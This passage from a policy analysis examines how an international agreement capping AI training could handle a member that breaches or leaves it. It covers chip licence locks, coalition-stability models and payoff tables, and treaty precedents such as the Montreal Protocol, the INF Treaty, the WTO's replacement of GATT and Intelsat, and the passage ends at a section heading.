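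A state that has left can attack the chips openly, which is harder to defend against than secret tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that the protective casing could not, at least at first, be considered tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. They propose random inspections to look for damage, but a state that had left would have sent the inspectors home and would have months to practise on spare chips.

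Manufacturers could also sabotage the system before delivery. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000 finished devices very thoroughly. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 devices, the chance falls to about 10%. This testing is reasonable protection against a secret training cluster but poor protection for a model because, as they note, a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract it.

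### A breacher with its own chips or half the data centres

These licences would not stop a state with independent production from making chips without the lock, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would. Few countries could do so today. MIRI notes that China is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain but is making slow progress. If it succeeds, the other members could disable the foreign chips in Chinese data centres but not the Chinese ones. They would have to rely on inspectors in the factories, who would probably leave when China left the agreement.

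The MIRI draft would require a state that leaves to give up its chip-making equipment as well as its chips. The state would then need years to rebuild its chip industry. If it refused to comply, it would keep both its factories and its chips, and the other members could respond only with sanctions or force.

In Forethought's project, the United States would host half of the computing capacity. If the project had a million chips, 500,000 would be in the United States and the other eight founders would have an average of 62,500 each. American engineers could disconnect the kill switches before the government announced that it was leaving, and American soldiers could keep everyone else out of the buildings. If the switches did work, the other founders might hesitate to use them, because they would have to destroy half of the project to save their share of it. They might be particularly hesitant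 if their own hospitals and banks used models that ran in those data centres.

The other founders could give the project's American data centres separate licences that expire on different days, so that they could stop a tenth of the chips as a warning without losing the use of the rest. They could also keep the United States from hosting a complete copy of the most capable model, though splitting a model between distant sites would make it slower and more expensive to run. No arrangement of keys would fully compensate for letting one state guard half of the hardware.

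### Using the controls against a compliant member

In the five-party example, the three governments that can stop Canada's illegal run can also shut down a law-abiding British data centre, because the chips check only the number of signatures, not the governments' reasons. The three might do this over a trade dispute unrelated to AI, or threaten it a week before a British election. A hacker could keep a forbidden cluster running by stealing three signing keys, or stop every chip in the five countries by disabling three signing offices.

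The designer of the lock could also hide a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each bloc build the protective casing for its rival's chips, since each would want a casing the other could not open. They advise against doing the same with the processor that checks licences, because one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest that each bloc could instead supply its own processor, and the device would lock down if the two processors' results differed. This would make it hard for one bloc to approve a forbidden run secretly, but either bloc could still stop a chip by making its own processor give a different result.

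Iran's experience shows how a state may react if it thinks others can cut off its supplies. In the 1970s it lent France about $1 billion towards a uranium enrichment plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake. It never received any enriched uranium from the plant, partly because the government that took power in 1979 initially cancelled Iran's orders. Iranian officials have since cited the affair as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A member that feared losing its licences might likewise fund its own chip industry, even if the chips were worse, and the other members would gradually lose the control the licences were meant to give them.

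Aarne and Petrie distinguish controls that let governments switch off particular users from rules that the chips apply to everyone. A chip that blocked any training run above the cap would affect Canada and the United Kingdom equally, so nobody could use it to win a trade dispute. But it also couldn't be used to punish a state for a breach committed on other chips. The five governments could combine the two approaches by renewing licences automatically unless an independent panel had found a breach. They could exempt a small reserve of chips for hospitals and other essential services, provided it was too small to train a model above the cap quickly enough to be useful. The panel would have to rule within days if a state had just given notice of withdrawal.

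## Whether the remaining members keep to the agreement

If the nine expel the home state in the ten-state case and it goes on training, each of the nine has to decide whether its own restraint is still worthwhile, and treaty law may let it suspend the cap for itself. Economists have studied a similar decision in environmental treaties since the early 1990s. Their models help to explain which agreements could lose a member and continue, though they can't predict what governments would do about AI.

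### Stable coalitions

A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Both conditions are hard to meet because outsiders benefit from the members' restraint too. If nine countries cut their emissions, the tenth gets the same climate without cutting its own.

No third party can enforce an agreement between states, so each member must find it worth keeping. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled this problem in two ways. In the first model, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of non-members all depend on one another. In the second, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can renegotiate after a violation. Both models suggest that agreements achieve little when very many countries share the resource that the agreement covers.

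*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a later, standard version of the model with an even bleaker result, in which at most three countries join. Members cut emissions more as the group grows, because each takes account of the benefit to all the others. In suitable units, a member of a group of three gets 2 and would also get 2 by leaving. In a group of four, it gets 4.5 but could get 6 by leaving, so the group shrinks back to three. Changing the cost of cuts or the harm from emissions does not change this limit. Harstad acknowledges that real agreements are often much larger.

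His result depends on the assumption that the others keep cooperating after one country leaves, although they cut less. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, discuss a competing concept of stability, in which a departure makes the remaining members break up and act alone. A country that left would then get nothing from their restraint, so each member has good reason to stay.

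This creates a dilemma for anyone drafting a removal clause. If the nine would keep to the cap after losing a member, each state can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. If they would abandon the cap, no state wants to leave, but a single breach could end the agreement.

### Ten states and the cost of restraint

A simple model shows how large the problem is. Each of *k* members loses 3.5 by restraining itself and gains 1 from the restraint of every member, including its own. Outsiders get the same gains without the loss. If no state restrains itself, every state gets zero. The units are arbitrary, and the model treats all states as equal for now.

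A member therefore gets *k* − 3.5. With three members that is −0.5, so they would do better to give up restraint, which benefits them only when there are at least four members.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three give up |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |

A group of four is stable because the agreement collapses if any member leaves, and an outsider's payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5 if it joined. In any larger group, a member gains 2.5 by leaving, since it saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 that its own restraint was worth to it. To keep all ten inside, the agreement has to give members a benefit worth at least 2.5 that outsiders do not get. If the benefit is exactly 2.5, each of the ten gets 9 whether it stays or leaves.

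### Threats that the members would rather not carry out

Suppose the home state breaches the cap and then promises to comply. If the nine forgive it, each gets 9 again. If they expel it, they lose its restraint and each gets 8, even if it does nothing more dangerous outside the agreement. The home state can work out in advance that the nine would do better to forgive it, so the threat of expulsion does not deter it. Barrett's second model deals with this by allowing only punishments that the members would not want to negotiate away when the time came to impose them.

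If the home state refuses to stop, however, the nine other members lose nothing by expelling it, because it won't show restraint whatever they do. Forgiving it would only let it keep the benefits of the agreement. Expulsion is therefore a believable threat against a state that keeps cheating. It is a weak threat against a state that cheats once and apologises, even though one training run may be all a developer needs.

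A threat of suspension is more credible than a threat of expulsion. If the nine withhold the benefit for a year from a state that has returned to the cap, they still benefit from its restraint, and each still gets a payoff of 9, while the suspended state gets 6.5. That state might prefer to leave, and the nine would have to be ready for that.

### When the expelled state races ahead

An expelled state that builds more powerful AI can do more harm than one that stops contributing. It might take the members' export markets or gain a military advantage over them. Let *s* be the extra loss to each remaining member from staying restrained while the expelled state races.

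With the benefit of 2.5, each of the nine now gets 9 − 3.5 + 2.5 − *s*, or 8 − *s*. If they all abandoned the cap, each would get zero. They are better off continuing together only if *s* is at most 8.

The states in a real agreement would not be equal. Suppose the breacher had supplied six of the ten units of restraint because it had most of the chips. The other nine supply four between them, so each gets 4 − 3.5 + 2.5 − *s*, and the limit falls from 8 to 3. A state with most of the chips would probably also cause a much larger *s* than a minor AI power would.

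Even these limits are generous, because they compare all nine continuing with all nine giving up. One of the nine equal members might do better by breaking away alone. If resuming training let it escape *s* entirely, it would get 8 from the others' restraint, compared with 8 − *s* for staying. The benefit would have to rise to 2.5 + *s* to keep it in the agreement. A small state could not escape *s* this way, since it could not catch up with the racer, so the concern is members with enough chips to try.

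### What the model leaves out

The most important simplification is that abandonment is worth zero. Anyone who accepts MIRI's premise that a race to superintelligence could kill everyone would set the value far lower. If it were −20, the nine equal members would do better to continue for any *s* up to 28. A government that regards AI mainly as an industry might find a race tolerable, so two members could agree on every fact about the expelled state and still disagree about whether to keep the cap.

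The model also assumes that restraint is visible, but a member of the ten-state agreement could stay inside, collect the benefit and train in secret. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) calls the term "self-enforcing" a bit misleading because it refers to an agreement's stability, not to enforcement once the agreement is in place.

The benefit is free in the model, although in practice someone has to pay for the data centres and chips. Each state in the model also decides only once, so it has no reputation to protect. Finke thinks reputation would be the main reason to comply if members could not switch off each other's hardware. He adds that it is uncertain how much a state with advanced AI would still gain from trading with states that lack it. A state that no longer needed its trading partners would care less about its reputation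 with them.

### Benefits reserved for members

Forethought would offer states in good standing equity, cheap access to AI models and trade rights, which are the kind of benefits the model requires. To qualify, a state must verifiably not have tried to train above the project's threshold without permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Full members would also get a larger say, profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy frontier chips.

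The offer would suit small countries better than large ones. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country outside the founding group qualified, China would get roughly 1% of the equity and Norway about 0.03%, but Norway would get about eight times as much per person. China would have to give up its own frontier models for that 1%. It might care more about the promise not to use AI against its sovereignty, if it believed that promise.

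The other members could make expulsion more credible by sharing out whatever equity the expelled developer forfeits, because they would then gain from enforcing the rules. They would also gain from a false accusation, which is a good reason to have an independent panel decide whether a breach occurred.

A limiting agreement has fewer benefits to offer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The team expects small economies to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is highest at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to pay for it.

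The value of these benefits depends on what a state can get elsewhere. If an expelled state keeps training, it may eventually sell better models than the members are allowed to build. Access to the members' models would then be worth less while *s* is rising.

### The ozone treaty's trade limits

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that put non-members at a disadvantage. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) explain in *Outcasting* that parties may trade certain of these chemicals only with other parties, and that a party that violates the Protocol can lose its trading rights. As an exception, Article 4 let the parties trade with a non-party if they found that it fully complied with the controls. This exception resembles Forethought's good standing. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Protocol.

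In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline to stop producing certain ozone-depleting chemicals. The other parties restricted its exports of them but did not expel it. Donor governments then helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. Combining a penalty with aid kept Russia in the agreement, and it suited a country that could not afford to comply. The approach would be less suited to an AI power that could comply but preferred not to.

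The trade limits were believable because they cost the members little. Refusing a non-party's chemicals protected the members' own producers, and industry was developing substitutes. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes a similar ban on imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, whose companies might otherwise undercut members' companies by spending less on safety.

Such a ban would be popular with the members' AI companies as long as the outsider's models were no better than theirs. If the outsider's models were much better, hospitals, banks and software companies in the nine would have to use worse tools, and would probably lobby against the ban. People can also use an online model through an intermediary far more easily than they can smuggle refrigerant. And members of an AI agreement could not ignore a rival's cheating as members of the ozone treaty could, because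 nobody gained a military advantage by making refrigerant after 1987.

### Enforcement by exclusion

Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro use the ozone treaty to illustrate what they call outcasting, which means enforcing law by denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation, without using force. International bodies usually leave outcasting to their member states. Hathaway and Shapiro treat Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers breach, as the simplest form, in which the injured state suspends the same kind of obligation that the other state broke.

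Retaliation in kind works for some treaties, such as trade agreements, where a country can answer a tariff with a tariff. But if one government seizes foreign investments and the others do the same in return, the investment treaty will soon collapse, because investors need security. Killing an endangered animal because another country killed one would further harm the species the treaty protects. Retaliation in kind would also fail for a training cap, because answering an illegal run with another run adds to the danger. The nine need a different kind of penalty, such as withholding chips or closing their markets.

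Hathaway and Shapiro also argue that a treaty should make exclusion mandatory if it is costly for the states that impose it. Otherwise each of the nine would prefer to keep selling chips while the other eight stopped. The two also argue that if states not directly harmed by the breach take part, a ruling should normally come first, because unfounded accusations could unravel the whole system.

Border officials can enforce the treaty on trade in endangered species without a prior ruling. They turn away any animal or plant that lacks the right documents, and a country outside the treaty can trade if its documents are equivalent. The automatic hold in the illustrative clause for the ten states is also fast, but an estimate of how much compute a run used is much easier to dispute than a missing permit.

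The International Coffee Agreement of 2007 sets an unusual test for expulsion: the council may exclude a member only if its breach "significantly impairs the operation" of the agreement. The member leaves 90 days after the council's decision. An AI council applying that test would have to consider what the breach had done to the agreement as well as how bad it was. It should also consider whether expulsion would do more damage than the breach.

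Hathaway and Shapiro accept that exclusion works only if there are benefits to withhold, and that it favours powerful states over weak ones. *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011) went further and argued that exclusion gets its force from interdependence between states, which makes cooperation valuable. In the ten-state case, Norway could hardly replace the chips it buys abroad, but a state with its own chip factories, laboratories and large home market could live with exclusion for years.

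### Minimum membership and an adjustable cap

Drafters can protect early members by having the agreement take effect only once enough states have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. In the model, the first three members lose by holding back, so an agreement that started with fewer than four would fail. An AI agreement could likewise require that its members hold a certain share of the world's computing power before it takes effect.

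If the agreement needed all ten members to stay in force, the remaining nine would probably rewrite that rule after a departure rather than obey it. The rule would give each member a strong reason to stay, because a state that left would get zero instead of 9. But if the departed state did not race, the other nine would get 8 each by carrying on.

The nine can also loosen the cap for a time instead of keeping it as it is or dropping it. Suppose each gives up a third of its restraint, which reduces the cost and the shared gain by a third. Suppose *s* also falls by a third, because the nine fall behind more slowly. The table shows what each of them would get, including the benefit of 2.5.

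| Extra loss *s* | Keep the cap | Relax it by a third | Abandon it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Relaxing the cap is the best choice when *s* is between 5.5 and 9.25. Below that range, the nine should keep the cap as it is, and above it, they would give up anyway. Relaxing the cap also punishes the expelled state, which then gets 6 from the others' restraint instead of 9. As a member, it would have got 6.5 even without the benefit.

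Harstad describes a related effect in one of his models, where a coalition that has lost a member may sign a short agreement so that the member can soon rejoin, instead of settling for a smaller group over many years. Short agreements are harmful because countries invest less in clean technology just before they negotiate again. The country that left bears some of that harm, which makes leaving less attractive and larger coalitions possible. Training caps have no obvious equivalent of the investment effect, but relaxing them only until a fixed date would also give the expelled state a chance to rejoin.

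Finke expects members to raise a cap in a series of small steps as AI becomes safer. Using the same steps after a breach is riskier, because when the relaxation ends, the nine can restore the old limit for new runs but can't undo the training done in the meantime. The table also leaves out any danger from the larger models that the nine would build.

### A coalition that controls the chips

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can hold without every country in it, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. It includes NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and the three companies that dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need, which are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If the United States, China and their close allies were all members, an outsider could not produce its own state-of-the-art chips. The members could refuse to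 sell to it, keep it off their cloud services and forbid their researchers to work for it. They would then have little to fear from it, and *s* would be small.

This is a good argument about most countries. If the nine expelled a state with few chips, they could probably keep to the cap themselves while they watched its data centres and waited for its hardware to wear out. The MIRI team accepts that better algorithms could in the extreme cancel out the coalition's advantage, but thinks a country short of chips would need many years to get that far.

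The argument does not extend to the two leaders, because it assumes that both are members. The MIRI team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. It also says the agreement could fail if governments with their own hardware are not sure they can stop a forbidden project, because they may then abandon the limits and join the race. A leading AI power outside the agreement would put them in that position.

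Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, reach a similar conclusion for the United States in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They think the country might be able to pause alone for a short time if its lead were large enough, and could use that time to negotiate, but that if its lead is small, the pause has to include China from the start.

The American lead appears to be small. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI. The gap in chips is probably much wider, if Bessent was right in November that China is many years behind.

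If the nine expelled China and it kept up its present pace, it would take about seven months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. If the United States needed three months to prepare and finish a large run, it would have to decide by the fourth month whether to resume training. The nine could keep to the cap for the first few months at fairly low risk, and China might struggle to get much further without foreign chips. This estimate is rough because a long-standing cap would itself have changed the gap between the two countries, but it suggests that a review after three months would be more useful than one after a year.

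Expelling the United States would be far worse for the others. They would begin seven months behind and stay restrained while the United States moved further ahead. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could slow its supply of new chips, at great cost to their own companies, but it would still have the world's largest stock of installed chips. In the model, the breacher in this case supplied most of the restraint, and *s* could easily be more than 3. The remaining members would probably do better to keep a breaching United States inside on poor terms than to expel it.

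### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what can happen when one of two leading powers stops complying with an agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but continued to observe the treaty for more than four years while trying to persuade Russia to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia announced that it would suspend its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

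Neither country had much reason to keep to the agreement alone. The United States was also worried about China, which had never been a party and had built up a large force of such missiles. China's buildup made the agreement less valuable to the United States even before it ended. A breach by one member of an AI agreement may likewise persuade others to leave if they already thought the agreement was too narrow.

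The United States could wait because the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, which kept *s* fairly low. A government bound by a training cap would have no lawful substitute for a larger model, and would probably lose patience sooner. The case also provides little evidence of how nine members would react to losing a tenth. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were formally parties after the Soviet Union broke up, but the treaty depended on two countries, and no group remained to carry it on. It is a reasonable comparison for an agreement that depends on American and Chinese restraint, but a poor one for an agreement that loses a minor AI power.

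### What happens to organisations when members leave

Most international organisations survive when a member leaves. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, but not if another body replaced or absorbed it. They then compared the risk of death in the year after a member announced its withdrawal with the risk at other times, allowing for factors such as size, region and purpose.

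On average, the study found no significant effect from a member's withdrawal, but the estimate is imprecise. It is consistent with anything from the risk falling by more than half to a roughly sixfold rise. Withdrawal by several members at once made no clear difference either. Some departures may help, because the member that leaves often disagreed with the rest. The departing state later returned in 40% of cases.

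Which state left mattered more. An organisation's risk of death was about five times as high after a founding member withdrew, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 20 times. Withdrawals by economically powerful members were associated with survival. The two authors suggest that a powerful state's departure can prompt reform or unite the others, and that such states often return. But the coefficient for these withdrawals is extreme, probably because no organisation in the sample died in the year after one. The result shows that immediate deaths were rare, but it isn't evidence that losing a powerful member is good for an organisation.

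The United States and China would be founders and powerful members of an agreement like MIRI's, so these two findings lead to opposite predictions for the states that matter most. The study also covers only withdrawals, which differ from expulsions because a withdrawing state usually chooses when to leave, while members that expel a state have at least agreed that it should go.

External shocks seem to kill more organisations than departures do. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) covers 561 organisations created between 1815 and 2006, of which 216 had ceased to exist by 2016, including those that merged or were replaced. Deaths rose sharply around the world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War. New organisations, small ones and those without strong central bodies were the most likely to die.

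Whether the remaining members keep to an agreement after one leaves can depend heavily on the organisation. On one day in November 1936, Germany left the commissions that managed shipping on the Danube, the Elbe, the Oder and the Rhine. The first three never met again, but the Rhine commission still operates. Germany's departure alone can't explain this difference.

An AI agreement would start with most of the risk factors that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies. It would be new, and organisations are most likely to end in their first three decades. It might be small. It would also deal with security, and security organisations have been more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. To reduce the risk, the drafters can give it a permanent secretariat and inspectorate and bring in more members before it has to punish anyone.

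More recent work is mildly encouraging. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits since 1914 and concluded that exits are not becoming more common. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, found that those that change after a member leaves or threatens to leave often become stronger.

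These studies measure whether an organisation exists, not whether its members keep their promises. An AI agreement whose members had stopped complying would still count as a survivor in both datasets as long as its council kept meeting and its secretariat stayed open. Parts of an organisation can also outlast it. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, found that legal arrangements, institutions or assets had passed to other bodies in 21 of 26 major organisations that had ended.

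## Re-founding the institution without the breacher

Members that cannot remove a breacher may still be able to replace the agreement with one that excludes it. In the ten-state case, the other nine would sign a new agreement with the same cap, move the inspectors to it and withdraw from the old one, leaving the home state as the old agreement's only member.

The nine would be unlikely to re-found the institution if they could simply suspend the breacher. Re-founding takes months, and every government that has to sign again can change its mind. It makes sense when the breacher can veto its own removal, as the United States could under both AI drafts, or when the agreement has no removal clause and the breacher can block an amendment to add one. In those cases the breacher would usually be a leading AI power, whose participation the others need most.

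An amendment would not solve the problem even if the home state could not block it, because Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets every party help negotiate an amendment and join the amended treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The nine are free, however, to negotiate a new treaty with whomever they like.

### Four ways to continue without a member

The nine could stay in the old treaty and either make a side agreement that adds rules among themselves or set up a parallel institution with its own council and staff. They could also sign a successor treaty and then withdraw from the old one together. Alternatively, the original drafters could have planned a renegotiation by fixing a date on which a new treaty replaces the first.

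| Form | The nine and the old treaty | What the home state keeps | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side agreement | They stay | All its rights | WTO appeal arrangement, 2020 |
| Parallel institution | They stay, but do most of their work elsewhere | All its rights, in a body that matters less | EU Fiscal Compact, 2012 |
| Successor treaty | They leave together | Its seat, and any assets it can hold on to | World Trade Organization, 1995 |
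| Planned renegotiation | The treaty ends on schedule | Only what the drafters promised it | Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 |

In December 2011 the United Kingdom blocked a change to the EU treaties that would have tightened the rules on government budgets. Twenty-five of the 27 members signed a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact, in March 2012, and it took effect the following January. The United Kingdom lost no rights in the EU, but it questioned whether the 25 could use the European Commission and the EU's court, which belonged to all 27.

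An informal group can exclude a member more easily than a treaty organization can. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the other G8 members refused to attend the group's summit in Sochi and met in Brussels as the G7. Russia had no treaty right to an invitation, no share of any assets and no inspectors to send home, so the other seven could exclude it just by meeting elsewhere.

### What a side agreement cannot take away

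Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties change a treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or duties and must not alter a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The states making the change normally have to notify the others first.

The nine could therefore promise each other more frequent inspections or set up their own dispute panel. They could not use a side agreement to take away the home state's vote or its right to buy chips. They also could not agree on a looser cap among themselves, since the cap is the purpose of the treaty. Any penalty for the home state would still need a basis in the law on breach.

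Trade negotiators ran into this limit in 1979. Some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty on tariffs and other trade barriers, signed extra codes on subjects such as subsidies and wanted to reserve the benefits for signatories. Developing countries resisted, as Lamp describes in *The club approach to multilateral trade lawmaking*. In November 1979 the whole membership declared that the codes did not affect non-signatories' existing rights, including the right to equal treatment. The United States then put extra duties on Indian industrial fasteners without first checking whether the imports had harmed American producers. It did make that check for countries whose commitments under the subsidies code it found satisfactory. India asked for a dispute panel, and the United States gave in, because it could not easily deny India equal treatment while both countries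 belonged to GATT.

A later side agreement has worked better, mainly because it takes nothing away from anyone. The United States had blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, so in 2020 a group of members agreed to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators. They relied on a clause in the WTO's dispute rules that already allowed arbitration, as EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* explains, so they did not need American consent. The members include China, Japan and the EU. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement reached 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

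The arrangement had resolved only two appeals by March 2026. The WTO's director-general argued that its real success was the members' promise not to block rulings against each other by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. That promise does not protect them in a dispute with the United States, which can still make such an appeal. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reported 25 of these appeals, four in the past year. A similar arrangement among the nine could replace a dispute panel that the home state had left empty, but only for disputes among the nine.

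Outsiders may also object when a smaller group uses the common institution. In March 2026, WTO members failed to renew their ban on customs duties on digital products such as software and films. By May, 60 of the 166 members had accepted a permanent ban among themselves. In July, the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning whether that agreement had any status in the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Under the WTO's founding treaty, such optional agreements create no rights or duties for members that have not accepted them. But adding one to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, so a single outsider can block it.

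### How the WTO replaced GATT

GATT was an unusually provisional treaty. Its drafters expected an International Trade Organization (ITO) to run it, but the ITO was never created. GATT itself never formally entered into force, and governments applied it provisionally from 1948. Its secretariat legally belonged to a commission set up to prepare for the ITO.

In 1986 GATT's members began the Uruguay Round of negotiations, which produced agreements on services, intellectual property and much else. Many developing countries did not want all of them. GATT's central rule on equal treatment could be changed only if every member agreed, and most other amendments would bind only the members that accepted them. A reluctant country could therefore have refused the new obligations and kept its old access to American and European markets.

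In *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, Steinberg (2009), a former lawyer for the US trade representative, describes a plan that American and European negotiators agreed on in 1991 and called "the power play". They would withdraw from GATT 1947 and sign GATT 1994, a legally separate treaty with essentially the same content. Withdrawal would end their duty to give every GATT member their best tariff treatment. They would then offer that treatment only to countries that accepted all the multilateral agreements of the new WTO. A country that refused would lose its guaranteed access to the two biggest markets in the world.

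Ministers signed the WTO agreement in April 1994, and the members later chose 1 January 1995 as its starting date, before many parliaments would have finished ratifying it. In September the trade news service SUNS (1994) reported that the United States intended to leave GATT 1947 as soon as it accepted the WTO. It could have done so on 60 days' notice because it applied GATT only provisionally. By December it seemed willing to let the two treaties overlap for a year. According to *One Year Cohabitation of WTO, GATT 1947* (Raghavan 1994), its condition was that only WTO rights and duties would apply between itself and other WTO members.

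WTO's *Institutions and Procedure* sets out the terms that the members of GATT settled on 8 December. GATT 1947 would end one year after the WTO started, or two at most. During the overlap, WTO members could deny latecomers any benefit that came only from the new agreements, and latecomers could not challenge this through GATT's dispute procedure. For the first seven months, governments that were still ratifying could attend nearly all WTO meetings, speak and see the documents, but not take part in decisions. Seventy-six of the 128 governments in GATT joined the WTO on the first day, and nearly all the others had joined by the spring of 1997.

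Some disputes could have ended up covered by neither treaty. Moore (1996), in *The Decisions Bridging the GATT 1947 and the WTO Agreement*, gives the example of anti-dumping duties, which governments put on imports sold at unfairly low prices. The new rules applied only to investigations requested after the WTO began. A government that objected to an earlier investigation had to be able to finish its case under the old code, and the members allowed two years for this. Moore calculated that a complicated case could take almost three years. An AI agreement would have the same problem with the developer's March run, so the nine should specify who completes the investigation of it.

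The power play is a good precedent for the legal method, but a much weaker one for excluding a state. Its purpose was to bring reluctant countries in, and any GATT member could avoid the loss by accepting the whole package. The nine would be turning away a state that might be willing to sign. GATT's members also ended the old treaty together, including governments that had not yet ratified the new one, while a breacher would be unlikely to vote to end a treaty in which it still had a seat. Most importantly, the two strongest members were the ones who left, and they took the markets everyone else wanted with them. If the United States were the breacher in an AI agreement, the others would be leaving behind the largest stock of chips.

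By 2009, Steinberg thought that even the United States and Europe could not repeat the manoeuvre. Europe had trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had agreements with 15. These contained their own promises of equal treatment, which would still apply after leaving the WTO. The nine could face the same problem. If the Netherlands had a separate treaty with the home state on supplying chip-making machines, a new AI agreement would not end it. The nine might also have to defend a chip embargo under WTO rules, probably by citing the national security exception.

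### Intelsat's interim stage

Intelsat's members planned their second treaty when they signed the first. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes, partly because the formula counted long-distance domestic telephone calls, including those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. On matters such as budgets and launches, it needed another 12.5 points from other members, but after 60 days of deadlock it needed only 8.5, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The European members could therefore delay such decisions but not block them on their own.

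Renegotiating the interim agreements took four years. According to Forethought, Intelsat's governing committee set out the alternatives in December 1968, and governments held their first conference the following February. A compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis of the draft in 1970. The conference agreed on a text in May 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. The interim agreements stayed in force until then, so Intelsat was never without a treaty. The new agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40%, gradually ended the American company COMSAT's management of the system by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems.

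However, the other members could not have gone ahead without the United States, which held more than half of the investment shares. The definitive agreements needed approval from two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the shares.

Forethought copies Intelsat's interim stage for its proposed AI project mainly to save time. A small group can agree quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later. Intelsat's founders signed only two years after the United States decided to create a global system. The United States gets the most influence over early decisions, and its partners get a promise of better terms. The interim stage is also meant to avoid making major decisions permanent before anyone knows what AGI will be like.

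A fixed renegotiation date could also give members a lawful way to exclude a breacher. Forethought's draft treaty has a rule for turning down an applicant, even one willing to invest and obey the rules, but no procedure for expelling a member. Once the interim treaty expires, every member is in effect an applicant. The drafters could agree at the start that only states that the inspectors have certified as compliant for the previous two years may sign the definitive treaty. The members would then not have to vote to remove the breacher, because its rights would expire with the interim treaty, as it had known from the start.

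Intelsat's founders promised that its definitive agreements would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, and would protect each member's investment. An AI agreement with similar promises would give a breacher a good argument for being let back in. The drafters would have to make the promise of membership conditional on compliance, and require that an excluded state be paid for its investment, minus any compensation it owed.

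Forethought's timetable is poorly suited to re-founding the institution without a breacher. The definitive treaty is due five years after AGI, a deadline that may depend on when an expert committee decides that AGI exists. If a member cheated in 2028 and the committee announced AGI in 2031, the others might have to wait until 2036. A calendar date every three or four years would be more useful, though it would also give every member a regular opportunity to leave. The new treaty must also be able to take effect without the breacher's approval.

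### Yugoslavia's seat

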